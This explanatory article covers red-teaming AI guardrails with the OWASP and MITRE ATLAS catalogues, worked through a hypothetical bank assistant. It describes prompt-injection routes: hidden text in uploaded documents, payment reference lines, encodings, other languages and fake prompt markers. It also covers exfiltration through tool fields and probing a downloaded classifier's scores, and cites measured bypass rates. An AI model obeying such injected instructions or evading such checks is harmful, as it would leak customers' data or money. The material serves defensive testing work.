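# Red-teaming AI guardrails with the OWASP and MITRE ATLAS attack catalogues

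## Guardrails and what it means to attack them in a test

A guardrail is a check that sits outside an AI model and inspects what goes into the model, what comes out of it, or what the model asks other software to do. It then allows, blocks or changes the material. Companies put guardrails around large language models (LLMs), the text-producing systems behind chatbots and AI assistants, because training a model to refuse harmful requests works only some of the time. Testers attack a guardrail to find out how well it works. Many take their attacks from two published catalogues: the lists of OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, and the ATLAS matrix of MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. OWASP's August 2026 edition again ranks prompt injection first, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

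Passing such a test shows only that the guardrail stopped those attacks. It is easy to misread a pass as showing that the guardrail would stop others, including ones that nobody has written down yet. A pass can also mean different things depending on where in the system the testers look.

### The path of a message

An imaginary bank has a customer-service assistant on its website that answers questions about accounts, reads documents that customers upload, and can use tools (here, small programs that look up a balance or start a transfer). A customer asks why the bank charged her a fee on Friday. Her message goes first to an input guardrail. If the guardrail allows it, the bank's software adds the message to the system prompt (the bank's standing instructions to the model) and sends both to the model. To get the transaction list, the model produces a tool call, a structured request that names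 a program and supplies its inputs. A second guardrail can check that request, for instance by confirming that the account number belongs to the logged-in customer. The program runs and its result returns to the model as more text. The model writes an answer, and an output guardrail checks it before the customer sees it.

The model therefore receives text from uploaded documents and tool results as well as from the chat box. An input guardrail that inspects only the customer's typed message misses the documents and tool results.

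Some of the rules that guardrails enforce are the bank's own. Etikala (2026), in *Add NeMo Guardrails to a LangGraph agent on OpenShift AI*, describes a banking agent much like this one and warns that without guardrails it might explain how to commit check fraud or help with a chocolate cake. The cake request is harmless, but a bank may well want to block it too. His example adds NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's toolkit for programming guardrails, as a proxy that inspects requests without any change to the agent's code.

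Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, write the arrangement, minus the tool call, as Filter(LLM(Filter(*P*))), which is read from the inside out, with *P* as the user's prompt. They count an attack as successful only if it passes both filters and the answer is harmful. Their measurements show why a guardrail's position matters. Against Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, they ran an attack that disguises a harmful request as a programming task. OpenAI's moderation filter flagged 5% of the attempts at the input and 24% at the output, and 76% passed both. The input check added practically nothing, since the output check alone would have let through the same 76%. Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, flagged 56% at the input and 61% at the output, and only 20% passed both, so the two checks caught partly different attempts. Prompt Guard,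 a smaller model that Meta trained to spot attack prompts, flagged every attempt at the input and 5% at the output, which is roughly what one would expect, since a harmful answer does not look like an attack prompt.

### How a guardrail reaches a verdict

The simplest guardrails are fixed rules. A pattern matcher can block any answer that contains a sixteen-digit card number, and a rule on tool calls can refuse a transfer from an account that the customer does not own. Rules take little compute, are easy to read, and always give the same result for the same input. But they miss cases that their writers did not anticipate, such as a card number spelled out in words. *AgentTrust* (2026) divides threats into those that rules can decide and those that they cannot. A rule can decide whether a customer owns an account, but not whether the customer is trying to talk the assistant out of its instructions,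 because there are too many ways to phrase the attempt.

For such cases, developers often train a classifier. They collect thousands of examples with labels such as "safe" and "unsafe" and adjust a model until its scores separate the two groups. Llama Guard began this way, when Meta trained its Llama-2-7B model further for safety classification, according to *ExpGuard* (2026). Llama Guard is a language model used as a classifier, so the kinds of guardrail overlap. In July 2026 Help Net Security's *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) still called Llama Guard 3 the most widely downloaded content-safety model. A classifier learns the categories in its training data, and *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that adding a category usually requires new labels or new training. Classifiers also perform worse on inputs unlike their training examples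 and against simple evasions, as *AgentTrust* notes.

Using a second language model as a judge avoids the retraining. The bank writes its policy in ordinary language, and the judge receives it with each message and decides whether the message complies. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard works this way. As 01net's *gpt-oss-safeguard, il nuovo passo di OpenAI verso la sicurezza open-source* explains, the model reads the policy itself, while a classifier has to infer it from examples. When a new scam appears, the bank can add a paragraph about it to the policy within hours. However, a judge is slower than a conventional classifier and needs more computing power. Cyril (2026), in *Benchmarking AI decision models against traditional guardrails*, frames the choice as one between the flexibility of judges and the reliability and portability of older methods.

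SingGuard-NSFA, an open-source guardrail for AI agents, has two modes. One writes out its reasoning for auditors, and the other returns only a classification, which takes 45 to 57 milliseconds per sample.

The attacker's text can influence the classifiers and judges that have to process it, a weakness that fixed rules mostly don't have. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), says in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that LLM-based detectors can also be attacked and may fail in the same cases as the model they monitor.

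### The score threshold

Most classifiers, and some judges, produce a score, for example from 0 to 1, and the guardrail blocks anything above a threshold the operator picks. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more honest customers. A guardrail's false positive rate is the share of legitimate inputs or outputs that it wrongly blocks. A test that omits this rate is close to worthless, because a guardrail that blocks everything stops every attack. Xin and colleagues addressed this by pairing each of their 417 harmful prompts with a harmless one on the same topic.

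Changing the threshold can't correct a classifier that ranks messages in the wrong order. Suppose the bank's classifier gives a score of 0.55 to a woman who asks how to get into her late father's account, and 0.50 to a thief who says he is helping his father and wants to skip the security code. A threshold of 0.6 lets both messages through, and a threshold of 0.4 blocks both. No threshold lets the daughter's message through and blocks the thief's, because hers has the higher score.

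Researchers measure the quality of the ranking with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) presents a guardrail for Russian and English with an AUROC of 0.985 on a Russian test set and 0.888 on Aegis-2.0, an English one. Its developers searched for a better threshold, but the one they found changed macro-F1, a score that combines missed attacks and false alarms, by less than 0.001. A team in that position can still adjust the threshold to trade one kind of error for the other, but it needs a better model to reduce errors overall.

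Many operators set more than one threshold. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (2026) reproduces one such recipe, published by TypeSafe, the company behind a decision-making model called Jev. The recipe sends a fixed list of questions with every input, including whether the message is a jailbreak attempt. A probability of 0.35 or more sends the message to review, and 0.70 or more triggers an action, usually a block. A high enough severity score turns a review into a block. A bypass is an attack that the guardrail should have stopped but let through. An attack that scores 0.50 is a bypass if the message goes on to the model while a copy waits for review, but not if the message is held until a person has looked at it. Testers should settle which case applies before they count bypasses. Because the recipe is public, an attacker can also read the questions in advance.

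### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is an input written to make a model produce what its rules forbid. For example, a children's reading app might use a model that must not give away the endings of stories. A child asks it to play a librarian who always reads the last page aloud, and the model, in character, reveals the ending. Role-play is one of the standard classes of jailbreak in NIST's taxonomy, alongside encodings, translation into less common languages and others.

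Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In the direct form, the user supplies the text. For example, a bank customer might tell the assistant to disregard its instructions about tone and answer in rhyme from now on. In the indirect form, someone else writes the text, and it reaches the model through a document or web page. For example, a customer might upload a removal firm's quotation and ask for a summary, unaware that the firm has added a line in white text on a white background telling any AI system to finish by recommending a brand of tea. The customer then gets the advertisement with the summary. With a more harmful instruction, she could lose data or money.

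Both forms work because an LLM receives instructions and data through one channel. The system prompt, the customer's question and the removal firm's quotation all arrive as text, and nothing in the channel marks which parts carry authority. NIST compares this to SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them.

An injected instruction can also be a jailbreak, but the difference matters when choosing a guardrail. A jailbreak usually aims to produce content that is objectionable in itself, so a harmful-content classifier has something to detect. An injected instruction can contain nothing objectionable. For example, "Send the summary to this address" becomes an attack because of who wrote it and where it appears.

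### What a test counts

Red-teaming means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its failures before anyone else does. Experts can write the attacks by hand, or a program can generate them. In the automated version NIST describes, one model writes attacks, the target responds, and a third model judges the response. NIST adds that current evaluations may underestimate what an attacker with more time, resources or luck could achieve.

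A tester has to decide what counts as a successful attack. Suppose the tester gives a bank's assistant a document with a hidden instruction to pay a stranger. If the input guardrail passes the document, the attack has bypassed the guardrail. But the model may ignore the instruction and summarise the document as asked. Or it may produce the tool call, and the payment system may reject the transfer because the customer never confirmed it. A tester can therefore judge an attack by whether the guardrail flagged it, whether the model complied, and whether any harm followed.

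The bypass rate is the share of attacks in a test that get past the guardrail. The attack success rate is the share of attacks that achieve their harmful goal against the whole system, model and guardrails together. It is not always clear which of the two rates a published figure is, and some attack success rates come from tests of a model with no guardrail.

| | The model would refuse | The model would comply |
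|---|---|---|
| **The guardrail blocks the attack** | No harm; either layer would have sufficed | No harm; the strict guardrail hides a weak model |
| **The guardrail lets the attack through** | No harm; the well-behaved model hides a weak guardrail | Harm can follow |

A tester who watches only for harm sees the same thing in three of these four cells: nothing happened.

*SoK*, a systematic review of jailbreak guardrails by Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), gives figures for all four. It tested Prompt Guard in front of two open models, Llama-3-8B and the more compliant Vicuna-13B, and counted an attack as successful when a third model gave the answer the top score for harm. Both models are old, so the figures illustrate the logic but are weak evidence about current products. Prompt Guard let through all 315 harmful prompts in Bengali. Llama-3-8B gave harmful answers to only 4.4% of them, compared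 with 25.4% for Vicuna. A team that tested only the Llama system would have seen more than 95% of the attacks fail and might have credited the guardrail, which had blocked none of them. Prompt Guard did block all 1,000 jailbreak prompts that earlier researchers had gathered from the internet, so none succeeded against either system. Without the guardrail, 7.8% of those prompts succeeded against Llama-3-8B and 47.4% against Vicuna.

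Multiplying the bypass rate by the model's own failure rate can give a poor estimate of the attack success rate. In the same experiments, Llama Guard, checking inputs only, let through 563 of those 1,000 prompts, whichever model it protected. Multiplying the rates gives about 44 successful attacks on Llama-3-8B and 267 on Vicuna, but the measured numbers were 62 and 194. Of the 437 blocked prompts, only 16 would have worked on Llama-3-8B without the guardrail, compared with 280 on Vicuna. The guardrail therefore removed about a fifth of the successful attacks on Llama-3-8B and nearly three-fifths of those on Vicuna.

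Testers therefore need to run the attacks against the guardrail alone, the model alone, and the two together, and repeat the tests when either part changes. If the bank replaces its model but keeps its input guardrail, a fixed test set (attacks written in advance that do not adapt to the guardrail) should give the same bypass rate at the input as before. The attack success rate can rise or fall, and so can the bypass rate of the output guardrail, which now has different answers to inspect.

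## What the OWASP and MITRE catalogues contain

The bank's testers need attacks to run against the guardrail, the model or the two together. Many teams begin with OWASP's list or MITRE's ATLAS matrix. OWASP's list ranks risks in applications built on LLMs. ATLAS records attacker behaviour, both what people have done to AI systems and what they have shown to be possible. Both catalogues contain descriptions rather than ready-made tests, so testers still have to write the attacks.

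### The ten OWASP entries

OWASP released the 2026 edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications at the start of August. In the ranking that SC Media gives, prompt injection comes first, followed by sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency. Supply chain is fourth, and data and model poisoning is fifth. The next three places go to unbounded consumption, misinformation and hidden context exposure. Vector and embedding weaknesses are ninth, and improper output handling is tenth.

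According to DCOD's *OWASP Top 10 LLM 2026* (2026), OWASP arranges the ten items by type in three rings, with entry points on the outside and damage in the centre.

The outer ring contains prompt injection, supply chain, and data and model poisoning. Supply chain covers third-party models, training data and other components that an attacker could tamper with or replace. Poisoning means corrupting a model or the data it learns from.

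The middle ring holds weaknesses that let an attack go further. Excessive agency means that an AI system has more functions, permissions or autonomy than its job needs. If the bank's assistant could close accounts, which no customer-service task requires, anyone who fooled the assistant could close accounts too. Hidden context exposure is the leak of text that the model receives but the user should not see, such as the system prompt or tool descriptions. Vector and embedding weaknesses affect the search layer that finds documents for the model. That layer turns each document into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and retrieves the documents whose embeddings are closest to the question's. An attacker may be able to plant a document that the search retrieves, or infer what another customer's documents contain. Improper output handling means that another program acts on the model's output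 without checking it, as when a web page automatically loads any link the model writes.

The centre contains sensitive information disclosure, unbounded consumption (requests that raise the operator's costs or slow the service for other users) and misinformation.

A single attack can therefore fall under several entries. Suppose the hidden line in the removal firm's quotation is an instruction to email the customer's statement to a stranger. The line is a prompt injection, giving the assistant an email tool it never needed is excessive agency, and leaking the statement is sensitive information disclosure.

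OWASP numbers the entries by rank, so the same number can refer to different risks in different editions, and a test report that cites a number without the year is ambiguous. According to the comparison in Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), LLM07 was system prompt leakage in 2025 and is misinformation in 2026. OWASP widened the scope of system prompt leakage, renamed it hidden context exposure, and moved it to LLM08.

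### How OWASP made the ranking

OWASP based earlier editions of its LLM Top 10 on votes by practitioners. For 2026, it gave the vote 75% of the weight and records of real incidents 25%, as Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) reports. The project's leaders did not want one noisy year of data to overturn practitioners' judgment. Two of those leaders, Lambros and Wilson (2026), confirm the weights and explain the method in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, which is their own exploratory analysis rather than an official OWASP document.

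Of 7,714 incident records, 6,639 had enough detail to classify. About 95% of those came from three public databases of software vulnerabilities, and the rest came from AIAAIC, a database of harms and controversies involving AI. Three language models read each record and assigned it to one of 20 candidate risks or to none. They assigned 2,394 records to none because those records described harms that involve no flaw in an LLM, such as mistaken identification by facial recognition. That left about 4,200 incidents as evidence for the 20 candidate risks.

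OWASP (2026) credits hundreds of experts with developing the guide, but the survey behind the ranking had about 29 respondents, according to Lambros and Wilson.

To combine the two, they put each risk's expert rank and its incident rate on a common scale, measured in standard deviations from the average:

score = 0.75 × (vote) + 0.25 × (incidents)

To cancel out the vote, an entry's incident figure has to be three times as far from the average in the opposite direction. The incident data still changed some entries' rankings. Misinformation came thirteenth of the 20 candidates in the survey but second in the incidents, and it rose from ninth to seventh on the published list.

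Lambros and Wilson repeated the calculation 16,000 times, drawing each input from its range of uncertainty. Prompt injection ranked in the top three in 99% of the runs and sensitive information disclosure in 95%. The calculation could not separate misinformation, hidden context exposure, vector and embedding weaknesses, and improper output handling at the bottom of the ranking, although OWASP's published list ranks them seventh to tenth. Data and model poisoning, unbounded consumption, and vector and embedding weaknesses were ranked by the vote alone, because nobody could estimate how many of their incidents the method had missed. When human reviewers checked the labels for vector and embedding weaknesses, only 13% were correct, compared with 93% for prompt injection.

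So the bank has good reason to test prompt injection early, but the rankings don't justify testing improper output handling (tenth) less than misinformation (seventh).

### Why prompt injection stays first

Prompt injection ranked first in the survey but twelfth by incident count, so it would have missed the list on incidents alone. In its document, OWASP attributes the gap to what it calls a defence effect: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database" (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine).

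That may well be true, but the incident data cannot confirm it. Confirming it would require a count of the attacks that defences blocked, and a public incident database contains only attacks that got through and were reported. Invicti, which sells security software, concludes that low counts mean the defences are working, but the evidence doesn't support that conclusion. Wilson himself told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injections faster than models are learning to detect them, which casts some doubt on the idea that defences explain the low count.

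At least four other explanations fit the same numbers.

In RockCyber's *Two witnesses disagree about prompt injection* (2026), one of the list's co-leads gives the first explanation. A vulnerability database records a specific flaw in a specific version of a product. Prompt injection seldom fits that description, because the model does what its developers built it to do, but with text that it should not have trusted. Often there is no patch to ship and no vendor who agrees that anything is broken. Since about 95% of the classified records came from such databases, this could explain much of the gap without assuming that defences are good.

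Labelling may also account for some of it. The models assigned each record to a single risk, but an injection that leaks data belongs under at least two. If a model labels the record by the damage, the injection isn't counted. Lambros and Wilson found that the models had trouble telling injection apart from hidden context exposure, because attackers often expose the hidden text to write a better injection.

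The estimate is also imprecise. The 90% interval for prompt injection's place in the incident ranking runs from fourth to eighteenth, so the data are consistent with a place in the top ten. Overall agreement between the two rankings was 0.20, with an interval from −0.16 to 0.57, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Finally, the voters may overrate prompt injection. Lambros and Wilson acknowledge that practitioners may rely on what they have read about recently and on the previous year's list, which ranked prompt injection first.

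The dispute doesn't matter much to a team choosing what to test, because under either explanation prompt injection can reach the bank's assistant, and a guardrail sits in its path. The low count is not evidence that the bank's own guardrail works.

### A second list for agents, and a manual

The LLM list treats the model as a component of an application. A separate OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications covers the risks of agents, which are AI systems that take actions as well as produce text. These risks arise when a model can call tools, keep memories between sessions and affect things elsewhere. CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI* says that OWASP published the agentic list on December 9, 2025, and that the list includes goal hijacking, tool misuse, privilege abuse, memory poisoning and rogue agents.

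The bank's assistant can start a transfer, so both lists apply to it. Using only the LLM list would leave gaps that OWASP's own voters noticed. In the survey for the 2026 edition, respondents ranked persistent memory poisoning fourth of the 20 candidates. In this attack, someone plants text in an agent's long-term memory to influence later sessions. Respondents ranked attacks on MCP, a common standard for connecting models to tools, seventh. The working group kept both off the published ten and is still tracking them. Both came sixteenth in the incident ranking, which Lambros and Wilson attribute to the threats being new. Invicti notes that OWASP widened the prompt injection entry to cover instructions that persist in memory, but a tester who works from the ten headings could easily miss that.

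OWASP added a guide to the testing itself in October 2026. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026) sets out eight phases:

1. Planning
2. Reconnaissance, which in security testing means gathering information about the target
3. Attack surface mapping, or listing the places where an attacker's text or files can enter
4. Exploitation, the attacks themselves
5. Persistence, which concerns whether an attacker can keep a foothold after the first success
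6. Impact assessment
7. Reporting
8. Remediation, or repair

The manual covers models, applications, agents and interfaces that accept images or sound. Under it, findings should be reproducible and outcomes measurable. Exploitation is the fourth of its eight phases, and running a downloaded set of attack prompts against the guardrail completes only part of that phase.

### What ATLAS records

ATLAS stands for Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems. MITRE modelled it on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of how intruders behave in ordinary computer networks, and kept the same structure.

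A tactic is the attacker's goal at one stage of an attack, such as reconnaissance or exfiltration (getting data out). A technique is a way of reaching that goal, and a sub-technique is a more specific version. For example, the technique AI Agent Context Poisoning corrupts the material an agent works from. Its two sub-techniques are Memory (planting text in the agent's long-term memory) and Thread (planting text in a single conversation). Mitigations are defensive measures linked to techniques. Case studies describe incidents and exercises, and list the techniques the attackers used. MITRE distributes all this in one data file, which a testing tool can read directly.

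Even a sub-technique is general. "Memory" covers both an instruction that a customer types into the chat and one that arrives in an uploaded invoice, in any language or wording. ATLAS does not supply the text of the attack or define what would count as success against a particular bank.

With version 5.0.0, in September 2025, MITRE added a label for how much evidence stands behind each technique. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines three levels:

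| Label | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Feasible | Someone has shown that the technique works in a research or academic setting |
| Demonstrated | A red team or a demonstration has shown that it works on a realistic AI-enabled system |
| Realized | An attacker has used it in a real incident against an AI-enabled system |

Users of the ATLAS website can now filter the matrix by this label, which is a sensible way to choose a starting point. The label records the best evidence anyone has presented for a technique. It does not measure how often attackers use the technique, how much damage they do with it, or how well a given guardrail handles it, so a technique labelled feasible may still work on the bank's assistant.

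### How the matrix grows

MITRE's figures for version 5.0.0 and the figures that Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* takes from MITRE's changelog for version 5.1.0 show fast growth over about two months:

| | 5.0.0 (September 2025) | 5.1.0 (November 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Tactics | 15 | 16 |
| Techniques | 66 | 84 |
| Sub-techniques | 46 | 56 |
| Mitigations | 26 | 32 |
| Case studies | 33 | 42 |

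The matrix has probably grown beyond its November total of 84 techniques, but by how much is unclear. AI Era's *MITRE Corporation* reports more than 18 new techniques in version 5.3.0, of January 2026, and names two additions in version 5.4.0, of February. AI Era's *MITRE ATLAS* gives the November totals for version 5.4.0, so at least one must be wrong. The earlier rise from 66 to 84 techniques was also 18, so AI Era may have attributed November's additions to January, or it may have copied an old total. MITRE's own account does not settle the matter. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, count more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques, more than 10 new mitigations and more than 20 new case studies from a project phase that ended with the April 2026 updates, but some of those may be among the 28 techniques and sub-techniques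 added by November.

MITRE has also moved to monthly releases, so a team that tests against ATLAS should record the version it used, just as it should give the year with an OWASP number.

New techniques come from several places, and anyone can propose one. Zenity, a company that secures AI agents, helped MITRE write the agent techniques in ATLAS version 5.0.0. Sixteen organisations took part in the project that Cunningham and Dotter describe, and five of them are banks, including Lloyds and JPMorganChase.

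MITRE also investigates incidents. In February 2026 its researchers analysed attacks involving OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can act without continuous human oversight. They compared the attackers' behaviour with the techniques already in ATLAS and looked for the steps that attackers depended on most (Sundar, 2026, *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*). According to AI Era, the investigation found seven new techniques.

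In each case the attack came before the entry. Someone has to carry out the attack, and someone has to notice it and write it up, before MITRE can decide whether it is new, name it and publish it. Even the lowest maturity label requires a working demonstration, so ATLAS excludes attacks that nobody has yet shown to work. Monthly releases shorten the wait for publication, but not the time it takes someone to notice the attack.

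MITRE can list a technique in the ATLAS matrix as feasible once a researcher has demonstrated it, even if no criminal has tried it. For example, MITRE added the Memory sub-technique in September 2025, and memory poisoning still had almost no public incidents when OWASP's leads counted them in 2026. However, the matrix will not contain a technique that an attacker has discovered and kept secret.

### Moving between the two

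The 2026 OWASP list has an appendix that maps its ten risks to nine outside frameworks, including ATLAS. A tester can start from a risk that the bank's managers care about, such as the disclosure of customer data, and use the appendix to find ATLAS techniques that lead to it. According to Invicti, the appendix refers to a fixed version of each framework. This keeps the references stable, but ATLAS changes every month, so the appendix will not include techniques that MITRE adds after the mapped version.

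MITRE has started to build something closer to runnable tests. Cunningham and Dotter describe guidance and scripted playbooks for imitating attackers, and the first scenarios include prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot. Cunningham and Dotter plan to release the code publicly and connect it to Caldera, MITRE's tool for automated attack exercises. The tester still chooses which versions of a technique the scripts carry out.

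### What a guardrail can affect

Many entries in both catalogues describe attacks that a guardrail has no opportunity to stop. A guardrail can stop an attack only if the harmful step passes through an input, an output or a tool call while the system is running, and the guardrail recognises it. The ten OWASP entries and ten ATLAS techniques and sub-techniques are sorted below by these two conditions.

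| Entry | Catalogue | Could a guardrail stop it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improper Output Handling | OWASP | Yes | The risk is a missing check on the output, and an output guardrail can supply one |
| Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation | ATLAS | Yes, for simple tools | A rule can refuse any call that sends data to a recipient who is not on a list |
| Prompt Injection | OWASP | In part | The text passes through the guardrail, but there are too many ways to phrase it |
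| LLM Prompt Injection: Triggered | ATLAS | In part | The text may look harmless until a later event sets it off |
| Sensitive Information Disclosure | OWASP | In part | A pattern matcher finds card numbers but not a secret put into other words |
| RAG Credential Harvesting | ATLAS | In part | Access keys often have a recognisable format, and ordinary passwords do not |
| Excessive Agency | OWASP | In part | A rule can block some tool calls, but the cause lies in the permissions |
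| AI Agent Tool Invocation | ATLAS | In part | A forged transfer from the customer's own account passes an ownership check |
| Unbounded Consumption | OWASP | In part | Caps limit the cost, but an attacker who uses up a shared cap still interrupts the service |
| Misinformation | OWASP | In part | A check against source documents misses errors in the documents |
| Hidden Context Exposure | OWASP | In part | An output guardrail can spot copied text more easily than a paraphrase |
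| Discover AI Agent Configuration: Tool Definitions | ATLAS | In part | An attacker can also work out what the tools do from how the assistant behaves |
| Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | OWASP | In part | A guardrail can inspect retrieved text but cannot separate customers' data in the database |
| AI Agent Context Poisoning: Memory | ATLAS | In part | A guardrail can inspect what enters memory, but a planted note may look like an ordinary preference |
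| Supply Chain | OWASP | No bearing | The attacker replaces a component before the system runs |
| Data and Model Poisoning | OWASP | No bearing | The damage happens while the model is learning |
| Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool | ATLAS | No bearing | The attacker acts in a public collection of tools, outside the bank |
| Modify AI Agent Configuration | ATLAS | No bearing | Someone who can edit the settings may be able to switch the guardrail off |
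| Credentials from AI Agent Configuration | ATLAS | No bearing | The attacker reads the settings directly, without going through the model |
| Escape to Host | ATLAS | No bearing | The attacker breaks out of an isolated program into the machine that runs it |

Some of these verdicts are debatable because they depend on how the operator has built the system. Improper output handling is a yes only if the guardrail's developers know which characters and links are dangerous to the program that receives the output. The exfiltration rule works for a tool that sends a statement to one of two addresses, but fails for a payment tool with a free-text reference field, where an attacker could put stolen data.

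Guardrails have no bearing on the act of poisoning a model, but an output guardrail might still catch a symptom, for instance if the poisoned model begins to print card numbers. If the model gives slightly wrong advice about fees, the answers will probably pass. An attacker can also replace the guardrail itself. Many companies download a safety classifier that someone else trained, and a tampered copy could approve whatever the attacker wanted.

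Six of the 20 entries fall outside a guardrail test, so the bank has to cover them in other ways, such as checking where its models come from and who can edit its settings. Another twelve apply only in part. The size of that part for the bank's own guardrail can't be found in either catalogue, so the bank's testers have to measure it.

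## Turning catalogue entries into guardrail tests

The same catalogue entry leads to different tests depending on who carries out the attack, so the bank's testers start by considering who might attack. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* recommends a similar order, in which testers set objectives and scope, study the system, and identify threats before designing attack scenarios. OWASP's eight-phase manual also puts planning and reconnaissance well before exploitation.

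### The threat model

A threat model is a written account of who might attack, which channel they would use, what they can see of the guardrail's behaviour, and how many tries they get.

From here on, the bank's assistant can also issue refunds and search the bank's own policy documents, and it keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. The team plans for three attackers:

| Attacker | Channel | What the attacker sees | Tries |
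|---|---|---|---|
| A customer who wants a refund that the bank doesn't owe | Chat box and uploads | The assistant's answer or a refusal | Dozens a day, until staff notice |
| A stranger who plants text where a customer's assistant will read it | A document or the reference line of a payment | Usually nothing | One per document or payment, but any number of those |
| A criminal with a private copy of the guardrail | The copy first, then the chat box | The exact score | Unlimited on the copy |

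The third attacker is realistic if the bank uses a guardrail that anyone can download, such as Llama Guard.

An attacker who sees scores learns something from every failure. If a rewording lowers the score from 0.91 to 0.84, the guardrail still blocks the message, but the attacker knows that the change helped. A bare verdict doesn't show how close the attempt came. A refusal can reveal even less, because the attacker may not know whether the guardrail or the model refused. But if the bank shows the same fixed message for every guardrail block, customers can tell when the guardrail has blocked them.

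A model can answer the same message differently each time, so the team should send each attack to the assistant several times. As garak's *Reporting* points out, an attacker who can keep retrying needs to succeed only once. An attack that works 5% of the time has a 64% chance of working at least once in 20 independent tries. A guardrail made of fixed rules gives the same verdict every time, so testing the rules alone takes only one try per attack.

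### From a technique to its variants

The team keeps a catalogue entry if one of the three attackers could carry out the attack, the assistant has the component it targets, and the harmful step passes through a guardrail. The team excludes ATLAS's Memory sub-technique because this assistant has no long-term memory. It also excludes data and model poisoning because the harmful step doesn't pass through a guardrail.

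Promptfoo is an open-source tool that generates attacks on LLM applications. Its *Red Team Plugins* lists access-control tests as not applicable to a system with a single user role. The bank should still run these tests, because a customer who asks for someone else's statement is attacking access control even though all customers have the same role. Promptfoo's *How to red team LLM Agents* more usefully suggests thinking of the agent as a user of an API (an interface through which programs call each other). The team can then list the calls that a dishonest user of the refund tool would make.

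Six ATLAS techniques remain. Each is too general to test directly, so the team breaks it into implementations, which are behaviourally distinct ways of carrying it out.

The team lists nine ways to deliver a prompt injection. A customer can type the instruction plainly, encode it, write it in another language, spread it over several messages, or surround it with fake copies of the markers that separate the system prompt from the customer's text. An uploaded document can carry the instruction in visible text, invisible text, or a scanned image. A stranger can put it in the reference line of a small payment, so that it reaches the model in a tool result when the customer asks about her transactions.

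Two attacks probably count as separate implementations if a guardrail could catch one and miss the other for a reason other than wording. For example, a guardrail that reads the text of a document can catch a hidden line but will miss a line inside a scanned image. The bank's team also counts an attack in another language as separate, though it could be seen as a rewording, because Prompt Guard let through every Bengali prompt in the experiments by Wang and colleagues. The boundary is a matter of judgement, and another team could list 20 implementations for the same six techniques, or 50.

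A large set of prompts can contain very few implementations. garak, an open-source scanner maintained by NVIDIA and outside contributors, groups its attacks into sets called probes. One probe hides instructions in business documents. According to garak's reference pages, it combines four documents, nine payloads (the content that the attacker wants in the answer), three wordings of the injected instruction and two openings. That makes 216 combinations for each web address that the attack tries to get into the answer, but only three ways of injecting the instruction: a direct command, a faked exchange between user and assistant, and a faked system message.

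Next, the team writes 25 variants of each implementation it has chosen to test. The variants share the same mechanism but differ in wording, length, surrounding document and the refund the attacker wants. The team also checks that the attacks can work when the guardrail is off. A program that only swaps synonyms produces 25 copies of one attack, so it is better to have several people write a few variants each before a model adds more.

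Finally, the team collects legitimate inputs that resemble the attacks. A customer might paste in a suspicious email that claims to come from the bank and ask whether it is genuine. Another might upload a contract with a clause that tells the reader to disregard all earlier versions, and a third might angrily demand, in capital letters, a refund that the bank does owe her. Promptfoo offers a set called XSTest, whose questions contain words that have both harmful and harmless meanings. XSTest can show whether a content classifier overreacts to single words, but a guardrail could pass it and still block the customer with the contract.

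### The bank's 300 attacks

The full plan lists 30 implementations. The team builds tests for 12 of them, with 25 variants each, which makes 300 attacks.

| ATLAS technique | What it would mean at the bank | Implementations listed | Implementations tested | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Prompt Injection | Text from a customer or a document overrides the bank's instructions | 9 | 4 | 100 |
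| LLM Prompt Injection: Triggered | An instruction in a document takes effect only when the customer later mentions a fee | 4 | 1 | 25 |
| AI Agent Tool Invocation | The assistant issues a refund that breaks the bank's rules | 6 | 3 | 75 |
| Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation | The reference field of a refund carries private data out of the bank | 4 | 1 | 25 |
| Data from AI Services: RAG Databases | An attacker extracts internal documents from the store that the assistant searches | 4 | 2 | 50 |
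| Discover AI Agent Configuration: Tool Definitions | An attacker learns which tools exist and what limits they have | 3 | 1 | 25 |
| **Total** | | **30** | **12** | **300** |

For prompt injection, the team picks the plain typed instruction, the encoded one, and the visible and hidden text in documents, which are the easiest to build. Spreading an instruction over several messages requires a script that can hold a conversation, and the scanned image requires software that reads scans. An attacker has no reason to prefer the implementations that were easy for the bank to test, so the remaining 18 could well include the more dangerous ones.

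Twenty-five variants is also a small sample for judging any one implementation. By default, garak calculates a confidence interval only when it has at least 30 results, so 25 variants sent once each would not produce one. Sending each variant twice would produce 50 results and an interval, but the bank would still have tested only 25 attacks.

### Testing the guardrail alone or in the pipeline

The team can send the 300 attacks straight to the guardrail and record its verdicts. At 57 milliseconds per input, the slower of the speeds reported for SingGuard-NSFA, the whole set would take about 17 seconds. Nothing else in the system can affect the result, so the team can see exactly which attacks the guardrail missed.

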